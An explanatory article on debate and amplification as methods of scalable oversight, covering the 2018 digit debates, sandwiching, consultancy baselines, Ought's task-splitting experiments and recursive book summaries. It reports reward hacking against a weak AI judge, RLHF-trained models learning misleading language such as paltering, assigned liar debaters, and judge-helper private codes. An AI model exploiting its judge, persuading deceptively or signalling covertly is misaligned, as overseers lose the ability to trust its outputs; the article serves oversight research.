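# Debate and amplification as ways to supervise AI: from digit images and human experiments to language models

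## Why debate and amplification were proposed, and how they are tested

Debate and amplification are two proposals for training AI systems to do work that their human supervisors cannot check by themselves. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, who may know much less than either of them, and each system is rewarded for winning. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones, giving those to copies of a model and combining the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Both are forms of scalable oversight, the field's term for methods by which a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable or better-informed system.

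### When the rater cannot tell

Companies train AI assistants partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second rates highly. This can teach a system to do things its raters cannot do, as long as they can recognise a good result. Someone with no idea how to move a robot's joints can still see whether the robot has done a backflip. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer is about as hard as working it out yourself, unless the system also has to explain it.

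For some tasks the assumption fails completely. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. A person might be able to tell after several years whether a policy had worked, but that is far too slow for training. Developers therefore use a quicker measure, such as user satisfaction, and a system trained hard to improve that measure may learn to make results look good even when they are not. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, argue that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, their ratings will train models merely to sound truthful.

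There is now good evidence that this happens. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a language model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of its answers received a perfect rating, an increase of 48%. On one benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers counted also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

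A cleaner demonstration comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and only source of reward. They kept the known answers out of training and used them only to measure accuracy. Accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting the judge's errors without doing the task better.

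### Alaska or Bali

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest version of the game. Two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then decides who won, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The judge's instructions can be as simple as "pick whoever said the most useful true thing".

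Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, which is hard to assess because there may be a better place that no one has mentioned. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and many people would side with him at this point. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At every step, the judge could have felt ready to decide while still missing something. The debate ends when one side no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind.

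The full case for Alaska or Bali is a huge tree of points and counterpoints. The debate can be short because it follows only one branch, picked by two opponents who each look for the weakest spot in the other's case. For the same reason, a debater may not change answers partway through. If Alice had met Bali with "no, Hawaii", Bob should have won, since Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. The debates are needed only for training, and once the system has learned, it can state its answer without one.

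The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with facts that the opponent also knows, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and Irving and colleagues hope that systems will find it by self-play, practising against copies of themselves as Go programs do. They treat the claim as an empirical one and list ways it could fail. For example, judges may cling to what they already believe or fail to follow the argument. They also admit that rewarding a very capable AI for being convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They reply that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a system to fool its reward, and that debate at least gives a second system a reason to expose the trick, but this reply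 also depends on the central claim.

In the original debate proposal, neither debater has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. Experimenters, however, usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, because they want to see whether a debater determined to lie can win.

### Splitting the question instead

The same traveller, who can compare two places but cannot survey a thousand, could instead use amplification. The traveller asks the model for the best destination in each half of the list, then chooses between the two answers. Each half can be split again, and about ten rounds of halving reduce a thousand places to pairs. In Irving and colleagues' comparison of the two methods, the debate can end after two moves (Alaska, Bali), while the number of rounds in amplification grows with the logarithm of the number of places.

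Amplification assumes that hard questions can be split into parts that a weaker overseer can handle and put back together. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is realistic for complex tasks, but their experiments could not show it because a hand-written algorithm did the splitting instead of a person. They also concede that solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

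Debate and amplification are closely related. Irving told Quanta Magazine, for *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that debate began as a variant of Christiano's scheme for breaking questions down. In basic amplification, the person has to think of the awkward questions, so a traveller who never thinks about passports never asks about them. Debate adds an opponent with a strong incentive to raise such problems.

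### Imitating a stronger system

In 2018 nobody could test debate or amplification on the systems they were meant for, because language models could barely hold a conversation, let alone out-argue a person. Programs could already beat any human at Go, but the rules of Go determine the winner, so there is no judge to persuade. A second difficulty remains even with better models. If a question is beyond the judge, it may also be beyond the experimenter, and then nobody can tell whether the judge got it right.

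The early solution was to leave the debaters' ability alone and limit what the judge could see. As Irving and colleagues put it, "we replace 'thinks better' with 'knows more'." The debaters see something hidden from the judge, such as an image of a handwritten digit or, in later work, a long story. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes the full image as a stand-in for information beyond human scale, and each pixel that a debater reveals as a stand-in for a point in a discussion. The experimenter holds the answer key and can make the information gap as wide as the test requires. But the judge needs some evidence that cannot be faked, because argument alone cannot settle a question about something the judge never sees. The story experiments therefore let debaters show the judge verified quotations.

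This design may test the wrong thing. A judge who has not read the story will benefit from almost anything that supplies the relevant passage, whereas a future overseer may have all the evidence and still not understand it. For this reason, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the gap between judge and debaters should ideally come from differences in many capabilities. The alternative design uses a capability gap, in which the judge sees the same material as the debaters but is less able.

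Gaps in ability or knowledge between debaters and judges are now easy to find. In one pairing in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the debater solved 62.5% of a set of abstract visual puzzles by itself and the judge solved 12.5%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated obscure scientific and technical developments before human judges with no expertise in them, and no information was hidden from the judges. These gaps still lack a clear description. Irving asked in Quanta Magazine, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" Benchmark scores don't answer this, because they show that one model is stronger but not in what respect.

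### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study how people oversee a model on tasks they cannot judge well themselves, while still scoring the results reliably. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, so that its ability is sandwiched between theirs. Cotra's example was health advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had more medical knowledge than the average forum user but did not reliably use it. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without help from the experts, who only check the answers at the end.

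In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a first, simplified version of this test, using answer keys instead of experts and ordinary chat instead of debate. On specialised exam questions, participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model, while the model alone scored at most 66%. The published estimate for experts was 90%. On questions about long stories, with five minutes for each question, participants averaged 49% alone and 77% with the model, while the model alone scored 67%. Readers with unlimited time scored about 94%.

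The samples were small, with four people per task after the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each group. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which no real overseer would, yet they sometimes accepted false claims that the model made confidently. Still, the experiment showed that the design works with existing models, and most debate experiments have kept its outline: an overseer who cannot answer reliably alone, a system better placed to answer, and correct answers that are withheld until the end.

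### Compared with what?

A typical experiment uses questions with two possible answers and reports judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the right one. Guessing gives 50%. Apart from that baseline, an accuracy figure means little without another to compare it with.

One comparison is with a judge who answers alone. If debate does not beat that, the debaters did not help. Another is consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge unopposed. In the usual version, the experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings. The third comparison is with a judge who can read the story that is hidden from the judge in a debate, which shows roughly the best result debate could achieve. Where nothing is hidden, the judge alone already has full access, so debate faces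 the much harder test of improving on the judge's own reading.

The choice of baseline can determine a study's main conclusion. In the invented example below, a judge answers questions about encyclopedia articles it has not seen, but it already knows a fair amount about their subjects. With debate, the judge answers 74% of the questions correctly.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Judge accuracy | Debate, at 74%, is |
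| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 61% | 13 points better |
| Judge alone | 76% | 2 points worse |
| Judge with full access | 90% | 16 points worse |

Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy here, but it didn't improve on the judge working alone. The consultancy figure is low because it averages two very different situations. For example, the judge might be right 88% of the time when the consultant defends the right answer and 34% when the consultant defends the wrong one. Consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time by design, which hurts the accuracy of a judge who trusts experts.

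Real results follow the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but had little or no advantage over the judge alone when nothing was hidden from the judge. They called consultancy a weak baseline. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested model judges that could not see the stories they were asked about. Accuracy was 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% for the judge alone, compared with about 92% for a judge with the text. Debate therefore beat the judge alone as well as consultancy. Quanta Magazine, reporting on both studies, described the 54% as coming from "debate-free" tests, although those judges had heard from a consultant. It also wrote that debate always led to more accuracy, which is true only in comparison with consultancy.

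*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the judge in consultancy is in much the same position as a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But in assigned consultancy, the AI must defend a wrong answer on half of all questions, which an ordinary assistant does not do. Roger, in *Open consultancy* (2024), therefore lets the AI choose which answer to argue for. Elasky and colleagues use that version because forcing the consultant to argue for wrong answers handicaps it. A win for debate over open consultancy is more informative than a win over assigned consultancy.

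### The experiments, in order

- 2018: programs debate handwritten digits before a judge that sees a few pixels, and amplification learns five toy computing tasks.
- 2020: people debating physics problems run into long false arguments whose flaw neither side can locate.
- 2022: short debates about long stories, with human debaters, give human judges no significant help. Language models begin to write critiques that help people find flaws in summaries.
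- 2023: Michael and colleagues give skilled human debaters more room, and judges reach 84%, against 74% with consultancy.
- 2024: Khan and colleagues put language models in the debaters' place, Kenton and colleagues extend the test to tasks with nothing hidden, and a New York University group trains debaters by self-play.
- May 2026: Elasky and colleagues find that debate helps weaker judges in three of five pairings of models.
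- August 2026: Kenton and colleagues find that training by debate reduces reward hacking.
- October 2026: Carro and colleagues report that human judges rise from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while weaker models mostly show no comparable gain.

For all of these, we ask whether the early designs, and the ways they failed with human participants, predicted what researchers later found with language models.

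## The 2018 digit debates: persuading a judge that sees a few pixels

Irving and colleagues held the first machine debates on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The debaters were programs that saw the whole image and argued by revealing pixels, without using sentences. The judge, a small neural network, had to identify the digit from only the four or six pixels they revealed.

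### How a game worked

The researchers first trained the judge, a basic image-recognition network from a software tutorial, on digits with all but six pixels blanked out. Those six were chosen at random from the inked part of the digit. After training, the network classified 59.4% of digits correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. A second judge, trained on four pixels, reached 48.2%.

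They then froze the judge's weights for the debates. Training the judge alongside the debaters would have required the correct labels, and debate is meant to work without them.

Each game had three steps:

1. One debater, whom the researchers had made honest, claims the true digit. The other, the liar, claims a different one. Both do this before the judge sees anything.
2. The debaters take turns revealing one inked pixel each, until the judge has six (three from each side) or four.
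3. The judge gives every digit a score, called a logit. Whichever of the two claimed digits has the higher logit wins, and the other eight don't count.

In the announcement of the work, Irving and colleagues describe a game in which the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would fit a 6. The honest debater replies with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink, and the judge decides the digit is a 5. Neither side can misreport a pixel, so the liar can mislead the judge only by choosing which true pixels to reveal.

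The debaters chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs also use. Before each move, the program tried out possible continuations to the end of the game, checked who would win, and spent more of its later tries on the moves that had done well. After 10,000 tries, it played the move it had tried most often. The debaters were not trained. Unlike any language model debater so far, they could query the actual judge as often as they needed on the very image under debate, so they approximated perfect play.

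The liar had some further help. For each image, the researchers played out all nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them worked. (Picking the best of nine noisy results flatters the liar, so they averaged three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, the main result below drops from 88.9% to 87.7%.)

### Why the liar has to commit

The researchers also ran a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. In this version, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

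| Pixels | Judge with random pixels | First to move | Honest side wins, no commitment | Honest side wins, with commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The honest side did better than random pixels in every row of the table. Requiring the liar to commit to a digit accounts for about half of that gain with six pixels and more than two thirds of it with four. Without that commitment, the honest debater has to rule out nine wrong digits with the same few pixels. Ink at the top right is good evidence against a 6, but it fits a 9, so an uncommitted liar can switch from one to the other. Once the liar has said "6", the honest debater can use every pixel to refute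 that claim. This is the same rule that stopped Alice from switching from Alaska to Hawaii.

Moving second helps too. A debater with a plan that wins when it moves first can also use that plan when moving second, by acting each time as if the opponent had not yet played its latest pixel. The delay doesn't matter because the judge sees only the final set of pixels, not their order. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if swapping the order changes the result a lot. By that test, the games without commitment look unreliable, since the honest side's win rate changed by 14 points with six pixels and 17 with four, depending on who started. With commitment, it changed by about 3 points.

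Even so, the liar won on 11.1% of images in the six-pixel game with commitment. The judge's errors on random pixels had no obvious pattern, but the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters may reveal only inked pixels. A 5 is roughly an 8 with some strokes missing, and the best evidence against the 8 is the blank space where those strokes would be, which the honest debater could not show. So at least some of the lies probably succeeded because the rules excluded the evidence against them, and a better debater would not have helped.

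### Compared with a lone consultant

Random pixels are a weak baseline. The 2018 experiment had no consultancy condition, in which one debater picks all the pixels, so it could not show whether the opponent helped the judge.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, makes the missing comparison. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows a frozen judge four of them. It also drops the assigned roles, so the first debater may make any claim, and its only goal is to win. Its opponent picks cells that lower the judge's confidence in the claim. The main measure is how often the first debater chooses to claim the truth, which is closer to what debate is supposed to achieve than the win rate of a debater that has to be honest.

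The post covers digits, pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The first two columns of figures below are for the judge without debaters, and the last two show how often the claim was true when the players searched the game exhaustively.

| Images | Judge, one random set of cells | Judge, averaged over all possible sets | Lone consultant | Debate, four turns |
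| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |

Debate beat consultancy by between 4.8 and 22.9 points across these datasets and altered versions of them. A smaller digit experiment in *my personal research agenda version 1* also gave about 95% for debate and 90% for consultancy. But even a consultant with no opponent and no duty to be honest scored 30 points above random cells on the digits. Averaging the judge's opinion over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, without any debaters, did about as well as debate.

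According to the post, a consultant searching through every set of cells will find the rare ones that fool the judge, and an opponent who controls half the cells makes this harder. This is a real benefit, a small case of an opponent preventing reward hacking, but it is more modest than the benefit in the theory of debate, where the opponent lets the judge settle questions it could not otherwise settle. So a good part of the 2018 jump from 59.4% to 88.9% may reflect how little six random pixels reveal about a digit.

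### Training the judge as well

The frozen judge was also at a disadvantage because it had learned from random pixels but had to rule on pixels picked to mislead it. When the LessWrong researchers trained judges on the debates, using the true labels, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. On digits, with a judge that could also see the first debater's claim, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%. The researchers don't rule out that larger judges could make better use of an opponent.

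Letting both sides defend the same answer, as the original proposal allows, also caused a problem. In one version, the second debater named its digit right after hearing the first, and it often named the same one. Neither side then had a reason to reveal anything useful. A judge that saw only the revealed cells got about 58% right, slightly worse than the original judge with random cells. The post's remedy is to have the second debater name its answer after all the evidence is out.

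Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, also train the judge, but in a game related to debate. One program, Merlin, picks pixels that help the judge, and another, Morgana, picks pixels that mislead it. The judge, Arthur, sees one selection at a time without knowing who picked it, and may answer "Don't know". The game includes Morgana because a judge and a helper who train together can develop a private code. In the paper's example, boats and islands appear equally often with sea and with sky. Merlin could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur would score perfectly even though the patches carry no information about which object is in the picture. Morgana breaks this code by showing sky from a picture of a boat, which Arthur would label an island. Including Morgana lets the researchers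 prove lower bounds on how informative Merlin's pixels must be, given how often Arthur is right with Merlin and how rarely Morgana fools him. On pairs of MNIST digits, the bounds were tight when the selections were large but loose when they were very small, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits.

### Questions on which the truth loses

Digits suit this kind of game because there is nearly always a short proof for the honest side to find. In the LessWrong post, the best four cells brought the frozen judge to 99.2%. Kovařík and Carey study what happens when no short proof exists. Their model, feature debate, replaces the image with a long list of facts, which the debaters reveal truthfully, one per turn. The judge updates its beliefs correctly, except that it ignores that the debaters chose which facts to show. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final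 belief does better.

If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater can reveal alone, the truth wins, because the honest debater can reveal them all. With one more fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the question is whether four switches are all on, each debater can reveal two facts, and the judge starts out thinking each switch is equally likely to be on or off. All four are on. The honest debater reveals two of them, and the liar reveals something irrelevant. The judge then gives the truth a one-in-four chance, even though every statement it heard was true and none supported the wrong answer.

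Debate can also fail in other ways, even if neither debater lies. If the question is whether an odd or even number of four switches are on, a judge who knows the state of three still has only a 50% chance of answering correctly. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The opponent must spend a turn revealing the solution, and with enough such problems the debate ends before the honest debater has made their case.

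Kovařík and Carey think that being able to make general claims, and then having to stand by them, is probably critical to debate. The model leaves this out, and revealing one pixel doesn't commit a debater to anything about the next.

### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a richer version of the game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. One player has to lie. Both can make any claim and draw rectangles on a blank canvas to show where things are, and each can reveal one pixel per game. The judge can be sure only of the revealed pixels.

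In the paper's example, Alice says truthfully that the picture shows a cat, and that a small rectangle marks the middle of its green eye. Bob is arguing for a dog and can't concede the green eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Bob then has to make up another claim consistent with his last one, and the argument narrows until they disagree about the colour of a single spot. Alice reveals that spot and wins.

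If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can expose her by revealing it, so if he doesn't, he is in effect conceding the point. The option to reveal a single pixel can therefore support claims about many pixels, even if nobody uses it. But revealing a pixel settles only its colour. The debaters still have to argue about whether a green pixel belongs to a cat's eye or a lawn, and the judge has to know enough about cats and lawns to follow the argument.

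Irving and colleagues report that the honest player tended to win in informal games at OpenAI. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard. They published no win rates and left formal experiments to future work, so the evidence is encouraging but anecdotal. The speed limit is another reason for caution, because some of the honest player's advantage came from how slowly people invent consistent details, and a capable AI system may not be slow at this.

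### Taking away the guaranteed pixel

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, also hid the image from the judge. Two models that could see the image debated a question about it before a language model that could not. The judge read two rounds of argument and each debater's description of the image, none of which was guaranteed to be correct. The researchers held debates only when the two models gave different answers, and each model defended its own.

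The strongest of the four debaters is the most informative case. On the disputed questions, it was right 55.0% of the time alone, while the judge was right 59.9% of the time with consultancy and 60.5% with debate. The gains were larger for the weakest model, where the figures were 30.7%, 46.5% and 59.3%, but a judge could gain a lot there just by siding with its opponents. The judge was blind but not otherwise weak, since it was a reasoning model with over four times as many parameters as the debaters. Debate worked here without guaranteed evidence, though for the best debater it barely improved on consultancy.

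### What a debate in words gives up

The digit game depended on four conditions: the evidence was always true, there were few possible answers, the debaters played almost perfectly, and the judge never changed.

Debaters in the digit game could only reveal pixels as they really were, but debaters using ordinary language can say false things. The story experiments restore part of that guarantee by verifying quotations. Leike and colleagues called the digit results promising, but asked whether truth keeps its advantage when statements are harder to check.

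The digit task has only ten possible answers, so the researchers could try every wrong answer as the lie. Multiple-choice tests also have a short list of wrong answers, but an open question has no complete list, and it may be unclear whether two answers differ.

Near-perfect play is the hardest condition of the digit game to reproduce in debates that use language. A digit has a limited number of inked pixels to reveal, but the number of possible sentences is practically endless, and no human judge will evaluate 10,000 trial arguments before each move. This makes the honest side's losses harder to interpret. In the digit game, a loss was probably due to the judge or the rules, because the honest debater had almost certainly found its best pixels. If an honest debater loses an argument in words, the lie may really have been stronger, or the debater may have missed a reply that would have won.

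Researchers can freeze a language model judge, as they froze the digit network, but a human judge learns from one debate to the next, gets tired, and may have an opinion on the question before the debate starts.

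## Amplification and task splitting, from human teams to language models

Amplification, unlike debate, depends on splitting the question well and combining the answers. In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written algorithm to do this. Other researchers have since tried using people and language models.

### The amplification loop

The method starts with a person, H, who splits questions and combines the answers, and a model, X, which answers the subquestions, at first at random. X needs far more examples than a person could produce this way, so the researchers also train an imitator, H′, to copy H's choices. Four processes run at the same time:

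1. H takes a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to X one after another, and gives an answer. The system records every choice H makes.
2. H′ trains on these records, learning to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place on many more questions, with X still answering the subquestions. This produces a stream of questions with answers.
4. X trains on that stream, learning to give the combined answer in a single step.

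A small version of one of the 2018 tasks shows how X improves. Suppose a table maps each of five numbers to another: 1 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 5, and 5 back to 1. The task is to find where 1 ends up after four moves. H can look up single moves, so it can answer any two-move question without help. X trains on those answers until it can produce them itself. H then splits the four-move question in half. H asks X where 1 ends up after two moves, and X returns 4. H asks where 4 ends up after two more, and X returns 5. H gives 5 as the final answer, and X trains on that as well. Once X has learned to answer four-move questions, H can answer an eight-move question by asking X two of them. In the real task, with tables of up to 64 entries, five such levels were enough to reach 63 moves.

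The algorithm that stood in for H split the five tasks like this:

| Task | Question | Split | Calls to the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated moves | Where is x after k moves? | Two questions of half the length, plus one lookup if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is x, if it depends on y and z? | Find y, find z, look up the result | 6,000 |
| Sums over patterns | What do all entries matching a pattern with blanks add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
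| Labels in a network | Which label belongs to x's group? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first stop, ask how far it is from there, add one | 24,000 |

X learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only thousands of examples of how to split a question. So learning to split a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it, at least when a good split exists and someone already knows it.

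The shortest-path split took some care to design. The algorithm chose the first stop by comparing two candidates and keeping the closer one, and it returned a question mark if the replies contradicted each other. Errors still built up slightly from level to level. On the repeated-moves task, H′ working with X was a little less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because several subanswers had to be right at once.

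At the end of training, X answers in one step, without the tree of subquestions. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because X can find a better method than the one it learned from. But a supervisor then can't check X's answer by reading through its steps.

### Ten minutes per programmer

Whether people can split interesting problems at all was a separate question that could be tested without machine learning. The non-profit Ought ran experiments with people in place of the copies of X. The experiments tested factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split into small tasks done by workers who each see only their own part.

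In the relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem before. In December 2018, Ought reported that 98 people had made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four. In the final count, 103 programmers had worked for a total of 48 hours and had still solved only four problems.

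The organisers estimated that one of these programmers working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay spent an average of 72 minutes on each, so by that estimate a lone programmer could have solved many of them in the same time. But nobody tested this, and some volunteers might not have solved the problems alone either. The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

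Players spent much of their time catching up. A player sometimes opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and could spend all ten minutes reading them. On one problem, 41 people took a turn and none of them fixed a mistake in a single line of code. Players made progress more easily when someone had left a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Ought's other experiment that year was structured more like amplification. Participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using software that arranged the work as a tree. Each person saw one question, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or pass subquestions to others. A reading question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split, so the hour-long sessions produced few answers. Ought still thought participants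 could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

### Checking an argument one step at a time

In 2019, Ought switched from asking participants to produce answers to having them judge answers, partly because the trees needed to answer any interesting question were becoming enormous. In the new design, two experts, one honest and one malicious, read a whole music review, and a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between them. Each question the judge asked the experts became a new contest for another judge.

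These trees also grew, and in the worst case 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a decision. To fix this, Ought had the two experts agree on one path to explore and concede everything else, which made the exercise much more like a debate.

The movie-review study, Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), used small trees of fixed size. An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

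The study covered 49 argument trees and 2,722 judgments. In the table below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| Depth | Argument | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The claim, with quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | The claim, with subclaims and quotations for each | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

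At depth 2, the method accepted eleven claims, only one of which was false. But this result depended on how the judges' estimates were combined into one verdict, and the researchers chose those settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth. The setting they chose for depth 2 came close to using only the most sceptical judge at each step. Using the middle estimate with a threshold of 75% lowered accuracy to 0.55. The researchers counted 33 correct verdicts at depth 1 and 34 at depth 2, so the extra level of argument added very little.

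Results depended so heavily on the settings because judges who saw the same step disagreed widely. They also gave most steps better than even odds, even when the claim was false. With a looser setting, the method wrongly accepted nine claims, and in eight cases judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. The rebuttals couldn't help much with this, because they consisted of quotations and missing evidence can't be quoted. For example, one false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. The facts that made this clear were scattered across the review, and a rebuttal could hold only 200 characters.

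Because every step had to pass, true claims were easily rejected. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes only 66% of the time. With the looser setting, the method rejected twelve true claims, and mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of those rejections.

These results come from small arguments written by Ought's own staff, who were told to choose claims that suited a tree of this size. The results show that people can sometimes spot a bad argument from one of its parts, but it is hard to see how the method would work for much longer arguments.

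### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI's researchers soon applied the idea to a real task with language models. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries in groups of about ten for the model to summarise again, and repeated this step until one summary was left.

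People supervised every level by writing example summaries or picking the better of two, and the model trained on this feedback. To judge a summary, a person only had to read one passage or one set of lower-level summaries. Without splitting the task, the person would have had to read the whole book, making each piece of feedback more than 50 times as expensive.

For the final test, the researchers paid two people to read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rate the summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, and more than 15% scored five, a score some human summaries also received. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

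One reason was that mistakes built up. Whole-book summaries were rated lower than summaries at any single level, and training on the upper levels brought no improvement. The supervisors also judged each summary only against the text directly below it, so a summary that repeated a falsehood from a lower level counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people check the original text, but their models could not read enough at once.

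This tested only half of amplification. A fixed program did the splitting, and the researchers never trained a model to summarise a book in one step. Still, it showed that people can give useful feedback on a task without seeing most of it.

### Errors that add up, and votes that remove them

Arithmetic makes the effect of errors easy to measure. EleutherAI, an open research group, asked GPT-3 to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. When the model worked from the inside out, writing down each step, it was right 66% of the time with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it answered directly, it was right 15%, 4% and 2% of the time. Splitting the task helped a great deal at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly as nesting increased. If each extra level had carried the same risk of error as the first, accuracy at three levels would have been about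 29%, so the steps must have become less reliable. The model did worse still when a function depended on several others, which in turn depended on several more, getting 22% right at one level and under 1% at three.

Ought concluded in 2019 that it needed to give each subtask to several people and let them vote. This multiplied the work in a process that was already too slow with people, but language models make it practical. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small OpenAI model received the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and produced one move. The system sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other, and it finished the puzzle without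 a mistake.

The mathematics behind this is simple. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong move. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

With one error per thousand votes, close to what the researchers measured, a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of finishing a million moves. A lead of two gives about a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%.

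Errors were not fully independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers found that very long or badly formatted answers were a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, so the system discarded them instead of repairing them. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

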